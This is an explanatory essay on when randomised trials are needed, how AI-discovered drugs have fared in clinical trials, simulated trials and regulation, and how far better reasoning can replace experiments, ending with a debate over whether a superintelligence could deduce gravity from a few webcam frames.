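Before 1922, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a few years, often much sooner. After insulin injections began, children close to death recovered within weeks, and nobody needed a randomised trial to be convinced that it worked. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) lists insulin with other treatments whose effects were similarly dramatic, including blood transfusion for severe bleeding, defibrillation for a heart that has stopped pumping, and ether for anaesthesia.

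They propose judging such effects by a ratio:

rate ratio = rate of improvement with treatment / rate of improvement without it

Glasziou and colleagues give the example of a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother covers the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within 10 seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed there for 720 periods of 10 seconds. Counting those periods as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, the ratio of the success rates with and without the treatment is 1 / (0.5/720), or 1,440. Because people tend to report successes, Glasziou and colleagues also looked for a series of cases, and found one in which the method had worked for 15 of 19 children.

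They suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, provided that the result is also unlikely to be due to chance. Confounding can distort a ratio only by a limited amount. In the example of the useless drug, severe patients were four times as likely to die as mild ones, so even if doctors had treated only mild patients, the death rates would have differed by a factor of four at most. A formula published by Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele in 2016 gives a more general limit. Confounding alone could produce a ratio of 10 if, for instance, a hidden factor were about 20 times as common in one group as in the other and also multiplied the risk by about 20. Doctors would probably notice such a factor. In the studies of hormone therapy, the ratio was only about 2, which ordinary confounding can easily produce.

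Smaller effects are harder to judge, even when the mechanism is clear. Some newborn babies' lungs cannot supply enough oxygen. In a treatment called ECMO, a machine adds oxygen to their blood outside the body. Early studies suggested it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Williamson, following Worrall's *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine* (2007), argues that this evidence and the well-understood mechanism were enough, and that babies died in later trials because they did not receive ECMO.

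A fourfold difference is below the threshold that Glasziou and colleagues propose, so they would have more reason to want a trial. In the largest trial, a British study published in 1996, 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 given ordinary care. ECMO worked, as its supporters had said, but the benefit was much smaller than the early studies had suggested, perhaps partly because the babies in the trial had a wider range of illnesses.

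Doctors could see without a trial that insulin saved children with type 1 diabetes, but they needed one to find out whether lowering blood sugar almost to normal would protect older people with type 2 diabetes from heart disease. People with higher blood sugar have more heart attacks, so the idea was reasonable. An American trial called ACCORD tested it on 10,251 patients. In 2008, its investigators stopped the intensive treatment early because 257 patients had died on it, compared with 203 on standard treatment.

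## How well can computers predict which drugs will work?

Nearly every drug that enters human trials has already worked in cells or animals, but about nine in ten fail. Computers can now find promising molecules much faster than chemists once could, and these molecules seem to get through the first safety trials more often. There is little evidence so far that they are also more likely to help patients.

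### Where drugs fail

Companies test a drug first for safety in a small number of people (Phase I), then for early evidence of benefit (Phase II), and finally in large trials meant to confirm the benefit (Phase III). The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, tracked almost 10,000 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The table applies the failure rates from that data to 1,000 drugs entering Phase I.

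| Stage | Share that fail | Drugs left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48% | 520 |
| Phase II | 71% | 150 |
| Phase III | 42% | 87 |
| Regulator's review | 9% | 79 |

Some other counts are higher. *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story published by KSL in October 2026, gives an approval rate of about 12%, which has changed little in decades. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the chance of getting through all three phases of clinical trials below 5%.

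Drugs that fail in the later phases most often do so because they don't help patients enough. Richard Harrison examined 174 drugs that failed in Phase II or III between 2013 and 2015 and for which the companies gave a reason. Of these, 52% did not work well enough and 24% were unsafe. Companies dropped most of the others for business reasons, which may sometimes have included disappointing results.

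A drug usually acts on a particular molecule in the body, called its target, which is most often a protein. The drug can fail because its target has little to do with the disease, because too little of the drug reaches the right tissue, or because the trial was badly designed. A failed trial therefore does not prove that the target was wrong.

### How much does a better test help?

Tests in cells and animals are a poor guide to which drugs will help patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a series of decisions based on imperfect tests. Each candidate drug has a true value, which is how much it would help patients, and a test score, such as the result of an experiment on mice. Nobody knows the true value before the clinical trials, so the company develops only the candidates that score above a cutoff.

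The quality of the test is the correlation between its scores and the candidates' true values, which Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it is no better than choosing at random. Good drugs are rare, so when the correlation is weak, most candidates above the cutoff are poor drugs that happened to do well in mice.

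A simplified version shows how the numbers work. Suppose a company tests n candidates and develops only the one with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and true values both follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

expected true value of the winner = correlation × expected highest score among n candidates

| Candidates tested | Expected highest score | True value if correlation is 0.4 | True value if correlation is 0.5 |
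|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

A company that tests 1,000 candidates with the better test finds a better drug than one that tests 10,000 with the worse test. For a company that already tests 10,000, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps almost as much as testing a million. This is because each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises the highest score by less than the one before, while raising the correlation improves the result in proportion.

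Scannell and Bosley found the same in their fuller model. When good drugs are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can help more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. They add that many people in the industry would consider such a difference small, or impossible to measure.

### Why didn't faster screening make drugs cheaper?

Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation. Scannell and colleagues called this trend "Eroom's law" in 2012, because it is the reverse of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. Meanwhile, the tools for drug discovery became far more productive. Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and from the mid-1990s the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell about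 tenfold.

The model shows how both could be true. If a company tests ten times as many candidates but the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected value of its best candidate drops from 1.62 to 1.54. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average correlation did fall, because researchers stop needing a good test once it has led to good drugs. A drug that kills bacteria in an infected mouse will often do the same in a patient, so researchers found good antibiotics quickly. They then moved on to diseases that still lacked good drugs, such as Alzheimer's, and for these diseases, results in mice tended to be a poor guide to results in patients. Companies also came to rely more on tests of single proteins, which are fast but leave out the rest of the body.

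This explanation is plausible but hard to check. To measure the correlation directly, a company would have to give patients some of the drugs that scored badly, and it has no reason to do that. The rising cost also has other explanations. A new drug has to improve on older ones that are now cheap, and regulators ask for more safety data than they did in the 1950s. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an investor in early-stage companies, attributes the trend mainly to the rising cost of clinical development. Low predictive validity would add to that cost too, since companies pay for the trials of drugs that fail. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell points out that almost all of those drugs had presumably worked pretty well in mice and cell lines.

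### AI-discovered drugs in trials

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group published the first analysis of how AI-discovered drugs had done in clinical trials. They looked at more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. These included old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use and drugs aimed at targets that AI had picked. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 that finished Phase I succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that finished Phase II.

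| | Succeeded | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | about 30% to 40% |

The Phase I result is probably too good to be due to chance. The Phase II result is consistent with AI having more than doubled the success rate or more than halved it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why the two phases might differ. Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the blood, and learned models are good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease.

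The choice of targets may also explain some of the success in Phase I. Most of the drugs acted on well-studied targets, often with familiar kinds of chemistry, so unexpected safety problems were less likely. But drugs for well-studied targets should also do better than average in Phase II, so an average result there is slightly disappointing.

Rentosertib is a more interesting test because the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills many patients within a few years. In Insilico's Phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients at 21 sites in China received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that patients tolerated the drug well and improved more at higher doses.

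Doctors measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals were 11 to 186 for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. They imply that the drug's advantage over placebo is between about −10 and 250 millilitres, so the drug may have a large benefit or none. The investigators designed the trial mainly to test safety, and it would take a larger, longer trial to show whether the drug extends patients' lives.

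Other AI-discovered drugs have done worse:

- Sumitomo and Exscientia's DSP-1181 went no further than Phase I, although *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favourable.
- Exscientia also stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.
- Recursion, which merged with Exscientia, shelved three drugs in May 2025. One of them, REC-994, had shown limited efficacy. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who called the decision "data-driven" and the industry's 90% failure rate unacceptable.
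- Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports.

These failures don't show that AI is worse than older methods, since most drugs fail whoever discovers them.

In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug discovered with heavy use of computer calculations, had succeeded in two large Phase III trials. Its target was already proven, because in 2022 regulators had approved another drug that acts on the same protein. In 2026 Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine also succeeded in Phase III. An algorithm chooses which mutations in each patient's tumour the vaccine should train the immune system to attack. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) considers this choice a decision about individual patients more than a new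 way of developing drugs. But the choice is still a prediction that affects whether the treatment works, and it has now been part of a successful randomised trial.

Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year in which a sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reached Phase III, so it should soon be easier to judge how well these drugs work. Some of the best-funded developers have no clinical record yet. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Google's spin-off Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 but had not begun a human trial.

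### Which stage would repay improvement most?

In August 2026 Andreas Bender and colleagues reviewed the field in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* and called the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the chance of success at each stage of drug development, and found that raising the chance of success in trials, especially around Phase II, would help most. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author of the review, describes the argument in *AI in Drug R&D*.

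The failure rates at the start of this section suggest why. Of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase I, 79 win approval. If companies could avoid a fifth of the failures in Phase I, 93 would. Avoiding a fifth of the failures in Phase III instead would raise the number to 90, and doing so in Phase II, where drugs fail most often, would raise it to 117.

Most AI work is on a much earlier stage, finding molecules that bind to a target. Shaywitz thinks this is because more data are available for that stage. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue, avoid affecting other proteins, be safe and improve the patient's health.

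The data are patchy even at the early stages. This Week in Cheminformatics' *Thirty three* cites an example from Bender and colleagues in which four widely used datasets on how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs share only 0.1% of their compounds. A chemist who wants a molecule with all four properties therefore has very few examples to teach a model how they go together. Results from one laboratory also may not hold in another, so pooling datasets can add errors as well as information.

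Bender and colleagues also distinguish validating a model from validating the process that uses it. Two models can have the same average accuracy, but one may be better at finding the few best compounds and the other at rejecting toxic ones. A company can learn which is more useful only by checking whether each one leads to better decisions about what to test or abandon.

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, puts more of the blame on ignorance of disease. In her view, AI has become good at designing drugs to act on a chosen target, but the target is often the wrong one. She wants researchers to measure how human cells and tissues respond to interventions, then build models of particular diseases instead of one model of the whole body. Human genetics offers some support for this approach. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed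 if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease.

Shaywitz adds that researchers do not always need to know the mechanism. A biomarker, meaning a measurement such as the level of a protein in the blood, could be enough if it reliably predicted what happens to patients. But showing that it does requires following many patients until their outcomes are known. The company that pays for this may also gain little, because its competitors can use the same biomarker, so Shaywitz thinks that public funders and disease charities may have to pay for some of it.

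### Simulated trials

Some companies now try to predict the results of trials. One approach is to train a statistical model on records of past drugs and trials, as Andrew Lo and colleagues at MIT did in 2019. Given two drugs in Phase II, one that later won approval and one that did not, their model ranked the approved one higher 78% of the time. Such a model can be useful to investors, but it relies on features such as the company's track record and explains little about how a drug works.

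BioinvestGPT, a small company in Copenhagen, says that it simulates the trial itself. It uses DNA sequences to build virtual patients who meet the trial's entry criteria, and gives them a model of the drug. In July 2026 the company sent Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. By October it had been right about five of the six whose results were known. KSL names these five:

| Drug or vaccine | Forecast that proved correct |
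|---|---|
| Del-desiran (a muscular dystrophy) | Failure |
| Melanoma vaccine | Success |
| Wainua (heart disease) | Weak benefit |
| Ziltivekimab (heart disease) | Failure |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | Success |

Because Reuters had the forecasts in advance, the company could not have fitted its model to the results. The forecast for del-desiran was also bold, because Novartis, the drug's maker, expected annual sales to peak at $5 billion, and its shares fell 11% when the trial failed. The successes were easier to predict. The melanoma vaccine, for example, had already done well in a Phase II trial.

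Six cases are too few to show how good the method is. Someone who tossed a coin for each trial would get at least five right 11% of the time. A fairer comparison is with an analyst who reads the earlier trials and is right about 70% of the time. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time is 3.8 times as likely as someone tossing a coin to get exactly five of six right, but only 1.2 times as likely as this analyst. So the result is some evidence that BioinvestGPT does better than chance, but almost none that it does better than an informed analyst.

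More forecasts would settle this fairly quickly. In December 2026 the company, which claims to be right more than 90% of the time, published forecasts for ten more trials at seven Nordic firms, according to Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026). If all ten were correct, a forecaster who is right 90% of the time would be about 14 times as likely as the analyst to produce the full record of 15 out of 16. That still wouldn't show that the simulated bodies are realistic, since a model can forecast well for other reasons.

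An imperfect simulation can still be worth running, because it takes a month or less and the industry spends some $140 billion a year on trials in people. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, another company that simulates trials, says the aim should be to run fewer trials that will fail. But a wrong prediction could lead a company to abandon a drug that would have worked. The company would probably never find out, because nobody would run the trial that would reveal the mistake.

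### What do US regulators accept from models?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts calculations in place of some experiments, mostly where a model interpolates between tested cases. In 2018 it allowed doctors to give the cancer drug nivolumab every four weeks instead of every two. The evidence came largely from a model of how the drug's level in the blood rises and falls, and of how patients in earlier trials responded to different levels. The FDA also accepts simulations of how some drugs affect each other's breakdown in the body.

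Computer models can replace some animal tests. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. A US law passed in 2022 removed the general requirement to test drugs on animals before testing them on people, and lists computer models among the alternatives.

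A learned model can also make a randomised trial smaller. Before treatment begins, the model predicts how each patient would do without the drug, and the investigators adjust the results for these predictions. For an outcome such as a change in blood pressure, the number of patients needed shrinks by a factor of about

1 − R²

where R is the correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. If R is 0.5, the trial needs a quarter fewer patients. Chance still decides who receives the drug, so a bad model wastes this opportunity but does not make a useless drug look effective.

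In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked companies that use AI to produce evidence to state exactly which question the model is used to answer, how much the decision depends on the model and how serious an error would be. It asked for more validation when more is at stake.

Simulations cannot replace the trials that show a drug works. American law normally requires evidence from well-controlled studies in people. In autumn 2026 US health regulators announced initiatives to speed up trials, and a federal health official told Reuters that these could help create a path for predictive AI in clinical development. For now, new drugs still have to pass Phase III trials.

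### Will more candidates mean more medicines?

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who invests in new biotechnology companies, believes in the value of AI but argued in an October 2026 essay that it will make the industry less productive for the next three to five years before making it more so (summarised in Pearlman, 2026, *The Power of the Gatekeeper*). Small teams can now design molecules that once required a large research department. But the models work best near what chemists already know, so the new candidates cluster on familiar targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. He expects these programmes to compete for patients, safety testing and manufacturing, and many to lose to existing treatments.

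Booth sees a precedent in the sequencing of the human genome. In 2001 a report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that it would give companies a large number of unproven targets, raising failures and costs. Productivity did fall for much of the following period, though other causes may have contributed. This time the problem is somewhat different, because the crowded targets are mostly proven. A new drug for such a target is more likely to work, but the company must show that it is better than its rivals. LifeSciVC's *Twenty Years In Early Stage Biotech VC (Part 1)* (2025) explains that this can take a large, late trial, whereas a small, early one may be enough to test a new biological idea.

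Developers of AI drugs accept much of this. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* (2026) predicts that AI will transform the industry unevenly, making molecules fast and cheap to design while companies still have to recruit patients and wait years for results. The version published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reports that the number of drugs in development per target has risen from two or three to seven or eight over two decades, and could reach 20 to 50 for the most attractive targets. On this view, the main opportunity is to make trials faster and get better at choosing which drugs to test.

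Others expect better discovery to help as well. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once it has more data on cells and populations, though Nelsen also wants regulatory reform. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, hopes to double the number of promising drugs the company can test successfully in late-stage trials. Boshoff says that AI already helps with tasks ranging from drafting documents to summarising safety reports, but that "this isn't solved in a day by AI".

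Scannell and Bosley's model helps show where the two sides differ. If AI only adds candidates, it moves a company down the table, where each tenfold increase in candidates brings a smaller gain than the last. The gain is smaller still if the new candidates share a target, because they will all fail if the target is wrong. If AI raises the correlation between early tests and benefit to patients, the gain could be large, but there are too few Phase II results so far to tell whether AI has raised it.

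Crowding can still be good for patients even when investors lose money. An earlier LifeSciVC post noted more than 200 obesity programmes based on the hormone GLP-1, and compared them to the many companies that once competed in ride-hailing. Most investors in such a race lose, but customers get the winning product. For a proven target like GLP-1, a hundred attempts may well produce a drug that is more effective or easier to take. For Alzheimer's disease, where researchers are less sure which targets matter, another hundred molecules aimed at the same protein would help much less than one good test of whether that protein drives the disease.

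## How far can better reasoning replace experiments?

A better reasoner needs fewer experiments, because it can choose more informative ones and learn more from each result. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that a machine much smarter than people would need very few. Information theory, the mathematics of how much someone can learn from a message or measurement, settles part of the question. Clever design cuts the number of tests a hundredfold for some problems, but others would require results from thousands of patients even with perfect reasoning.

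### How much can one experiment teach?

Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium, but has no idea which. Information theorists measure such uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit, and each doubling adds another, so the chemist's uncertainty is 10 bits (1,024 is 2^10). If the possibilities have unequal probabilities p, the uncertainty is

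H = −(sum of p × log₂ p)

Nobody knows an experiment's outcome beforehand, so a researcher has to judge a design by what it would teach on average. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed using information theory for this, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. The usual measure is the expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ given y)

Here θ is whatever the researcher wants to learn and y is the outcome. The average covers every possible outcome, weighted by its probability. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, also give an equivalent form:

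expected information gain = H(y) − average of H(y given θ)

The last term is noise, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the researcher knew the truth. So the best experiment has an outcome that the researcher cannot predict now but could predict if they knew the truth.

If the chemist's test never makes mistakes, the gain depends only on how unpredictable the result is. The chemist can test a mixture of several compounds, and the result will be positive if the active one is in the mixture.

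| Compounds in the mixture | Chance of a positive result | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.34 |
| 256 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 512 | 50% | 1 |

A chemist who tests the compounds one at a time may need 1,023 tests, and will need about 512 on average, but always testing half of the remaining candidates together takes only ten. The ten tests can also run at the same time. The chemist labels the compounds with ten-digit binary numbers from 0 to 1,023, and puts a compound into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, into the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. Each test result then gives one digit of the active compound's number.

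No reasoner, however intelligent, can guarantee finding the right answer among 1,024 possibilities with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine results can form only 512 patterns.

Statisticians call the method group testing. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace it to Robert Dorfman, who suggested in 1943 that the US army could save syphilis tests by mixing recruits' blood samples. The method works best when positives are rare. If more than about 37% of the samples are positive, no scheme that guarantees the right answer beats testing every sample separately.

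In practice, chemistry limits the savings further. A mixture of 512 compounds can contain only a little of each. *Considerations for designing chemical screening strategies in plant biology* notes that compounds in a mixture may also react with one another or cancel out one another's effects. *Combinatorial group testing for efficient scaling across biological applications* (2026) describes a search for one sample among 96 that contained a drug known to bind a human enzyme. A design with 20 mixtures found it. A design with seven, the smallest number that could work, used larger mixtures and found it only after the researchers raised the concentration tenfold. *Design and Analysis Strategies for Pooling in High Throughput Screening* (2026) describes a search for new antimicrobial drugs that tested up to 1,280 compounds in 320 mixtures, a fourfold saving. Better chemistry might increase that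 saving.

### Noise and the size of a trial

Even if doctors knew exactly how well a drug worked, they could not be sure whether a particular patient would survive, because survival also depends on things nobody can predict. Suppose 10% of patients with a disease die within a year, and a new drug is equally likely to cut this to 8% or to do nothing. The outcome of one patient who takes the drug then provides roughly 0.0009 bits of information about whether it works. A good test in the chemist's search provides over a thousand times as much.

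Researchers therefore have to combine the results of many patients. A standard formula for the number needed in each group of a randomised trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the drug. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm from a useless drug at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. For death rates of 10% and 8%, the trial needs about 3,200 patients per group. With only 300 per group, the drug would prevent about six deaths, but even if it did nothing, the groups would differ by seven or more deaths over a third of the time.

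Good reasoning can reduce this number if it leads to a better trial:

| Trial | Death rates compared | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
| Patients at twice the risk | 20% and 16% | 1,440 |
| Only the quarter of patients whom the drug helps | 10% and 2% | 130 |

In the last row, the drug prevents as many deaths overall as in the first, but the researchers know in advance which patients will benefit, perhaps from genetics or an earlier trial. More precise measurement can also allow a smaller trial, as can a model that predicts how each patient would do without the drug. A researcher who already has strong evidence that the drug works may accept a smaller trial too.

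More reasoning about the same outcomes can't replace data from more patients. According to the data processing inequality, a calculation can lose some of the information that data contain about a question, but it can never add to it. A careful analyst may find information that a careless one missed. But if the records show only who took the drug and who died, four totals (deaths and survivors, with and without the drug) already contain everything the records can reveal about the drug's average effect.

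This limit also holds in principle for any given set of records. The figure of 3,200 is a weaker limit, since it applies only to trials that count deaths in patients like these. Someone may find a measurement that shows within days whether the drug is working, but they would still have to show that this measurement, unlike the suppression of extra heartbeats, tracks survival.

### Waiting for the previous result

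Researchers often cannot design an experiment until they know the result of an earlier one, a situation called serial dependence. Ten such experiments at six months each take five years, even if the researchers need no time to think between them.

Preparing for every possible result can save time. Suppose each of the ten experiments has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Then 1,023 experiments might be needed (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512), and a laboratory with enough money could run them all in the first six months. This fails if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mice, or if a result is one that nobody anticipated, because the experiment that should follow won't have been prepared.

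A clever design sometimes removes the need to choose each test from earlier results, with few or no extra tests, as the binary numbering did. Aldridge and colleagues consider a chemist looking for several active compounds. If the chemist plans all the tests in advance and insists on certainty, the number of tests grows roughly as the square of the number of active compounds. If each test can depend on earlier results, it grows slightly more slowly than the number of active compounds. But if active compounds are rare enough, a chemist who accepts a small chance of error can plan everything in advance and need hardly any more tests than with step-by-step testing.

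Rainforth and colleagues conclude that choosing each experiment based on earlier results is usually more effective than fixing the whole series beforehand. They add that the method is only as good as the researcher's model of the experiment. A researcher with a wrong model may choose a poor experiment even after calculating very precisely which one is most informative.

### When two hypotheses predict the same data

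Suppose the chemist learns that two of the 1,024 compounds are active, not one, and runs the same ten tests. If the active compounds are numbers 1 and 2, which end in 01 and 10 in binary, the last two mixtures are positive and the others negative. But compounds 1 and 3 would give the same results, since 3 ends in 11. The chemist could not work out which pair is active, however long they studied the ten results. Testing compound 3 alone would distinguish the two pairs.

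If two hypotheses predict the same probability for each outcome of an experiment, the experiment gives no information about which is right, however often someone repeats it. Philosophers call this underdetermination of theory by data. For example, records of who took a drug and who recovered can't show whether the drug works if they fit equally well with a useless drug and with one that would help patients who never received it.

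A scientist may still prefer the simpler hypothesis, often sensibly. But this preference comes from beliefs about which kinds of hypothesis tend to be true, not from the data, and it can mislead. In 1859, an undiscovered planet probably seemed a simpler explanation of Mercury's motion than a new theory of gravity, which turned out to be the correct explanation.

When two hypotheses both fit the results of past experiments, a new experiment could tell them apart in most cases. If two theories agreed about every possible observation, no experiment could decide between them, but engineers would not need one, since both theories would give the same answer to any practical question.

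### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people greatly underestimate how much a superior mind could learn from a few observations. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures from another universe. The people who receive the pictures live in a world with far more minds like Einstein's than ours, and they have ten years to study each one. After a handful of pictures, they have worked out much of the other universe's physics.

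Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity after three frames, though it might rank Newton's theory higher.

He accepts that information theory limits how much can be learned from data. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit that is unrelated to the question rules out none. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything people have achieved. A raw count of bits seems to support his view, since a small webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up over seven million bits, while the chemist needed only ten to find one compound among 1,024.

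But most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) goes through what each frame could reveal. The first frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly, the second might suggest that it is a solid object in three dimensions. The third could show that objects accelerate. After that, each frame adds less, and a higher-resolution camera does not help if its images contain no relevant information.

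The frames would not show that masses attract one another. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, far too little for a webcam to detect. titotal gives an even smaller figure. A light breeze would push the apples much harder. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and protection from draughts to measure this attraction in the laboratory in 1798.

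Explanations other than Newton's fit the falling apple equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, so a reasoner who preferred simple hypotheses might well rank it lower. General relativity is even harder to support. Near the Earth's surface, it changes the apple's path by only about a billionth of the distance fallen. A reasoner who did not know the exact strength of gravity there could explain that difference by assuming a slightly different strength.

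titotal adds that the sample pictures of an apple and grass in the essay were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. Nobody could have deduced from them which theory is true of the real world.

Some readers replied that the light in the picture might be more informative than the apple's fall. Shadows and colours on the apple could suggest the laws of electromagnetism, and those laws lead towards relativity. Another reader pointed out that a reasoner would also have to guess that a camera exists and how it turns a scene into numbers, and that these guesses would take more assumptions than the laws of physics do.

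titotal argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, that the reasoner would think Newton's law very likely after three frames and general relativity fairly likely after one. Both writers can be right about their own version. Mathematicians had invented the geometry that general relativity uses before Einstein needed it, so an ideal reasoner might well write the theory down as one possibility among many. But three frames would give it almost no reason to choose that possibility. Even in the story, two theories survive years of study of the first picture, and people find out which is better only when the second picture arrives. The third forces them to revise the winner.

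titotal's argument sets a limit in principle on what those frames can reveal. It sets no limit on an AI that can read physics textbooks or use a telescope, and titotal agrees that no real AI would be confined to a few frames.

### What did Einstein have to go on?

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares return to Einstein in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that Einstein found general relativity with very little data, and that the theory was clearly correct before the 1919 eclipse because it already explained Mercury's orbit.

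Einstein's data could be stated briefly, but they took thousands of measurements to establish. He knew that all objects fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in 20 million in 1889. He had his special theory of relativity, which grew out of decades of work on electricity and light. Astronomers had found an unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit. Newton's law worked almost perfectly for the other planets, so any new theory had to give nearly the same answers for them.

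They did not leave Einstein's theory as the only possibility. Several others explained some or all of the same facts, and more appeared later:

| Theory | Extra motion of Mercury (arcseconds per century) | What counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law with a slightly different power of distance (Asaph Hall, 1894) | 43, after adjustment | The Moon's motion |
| Newton's law with dust near the Sun (Hugo von Seeliger, 1906) | 43, after adjustment | Light bending, and too little dust |
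| Gunnar Nordström's theory (1913) | −7 | Mercury, and later light bending |
| Einstein's earlier theory (1913) | 18 | Mercury |
| General relativity (1915) | 43 | |
| Alfred North Whitehead's theory (1922) | 43 | Measurements of tides in the solid Earth, in 1971 |
| Carl Brans and Robert Dicke's theory (1961) | Close to 43, after adjustment | Nothing decisive, but radio signals from a space probe in 2003 left it little room to differ from Einstein's |

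Hall, for example, changed the exponent of distance in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 2.00000016. This gave the right motion for Mercury, but it also changed the Moon's predicted orbit by an amount that astronomers could rule out.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have been right to prefer general relativity at the end of 1915. It explained Mercury's motion without adjustable parameters, while the rival theories that matched that motion had been fitted to it. Better reasoning might also have saved Einstein some of the two years he had spent on his earlier theory. But calling general relativity "clearly correct" at that point is too strong. Whitehead's later theory made the same predictions as general relativity for Mercury and light bending, and physicists needed other measurements to reject it.

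The 1919 eclipse tested the theory on new data three and a half years after Einstein finished it, not eight years after, as they also say. Eight years is the time from 1911, when he published his first prediction, which was half the correct size. An earlier measurement could have shown him the mistake.

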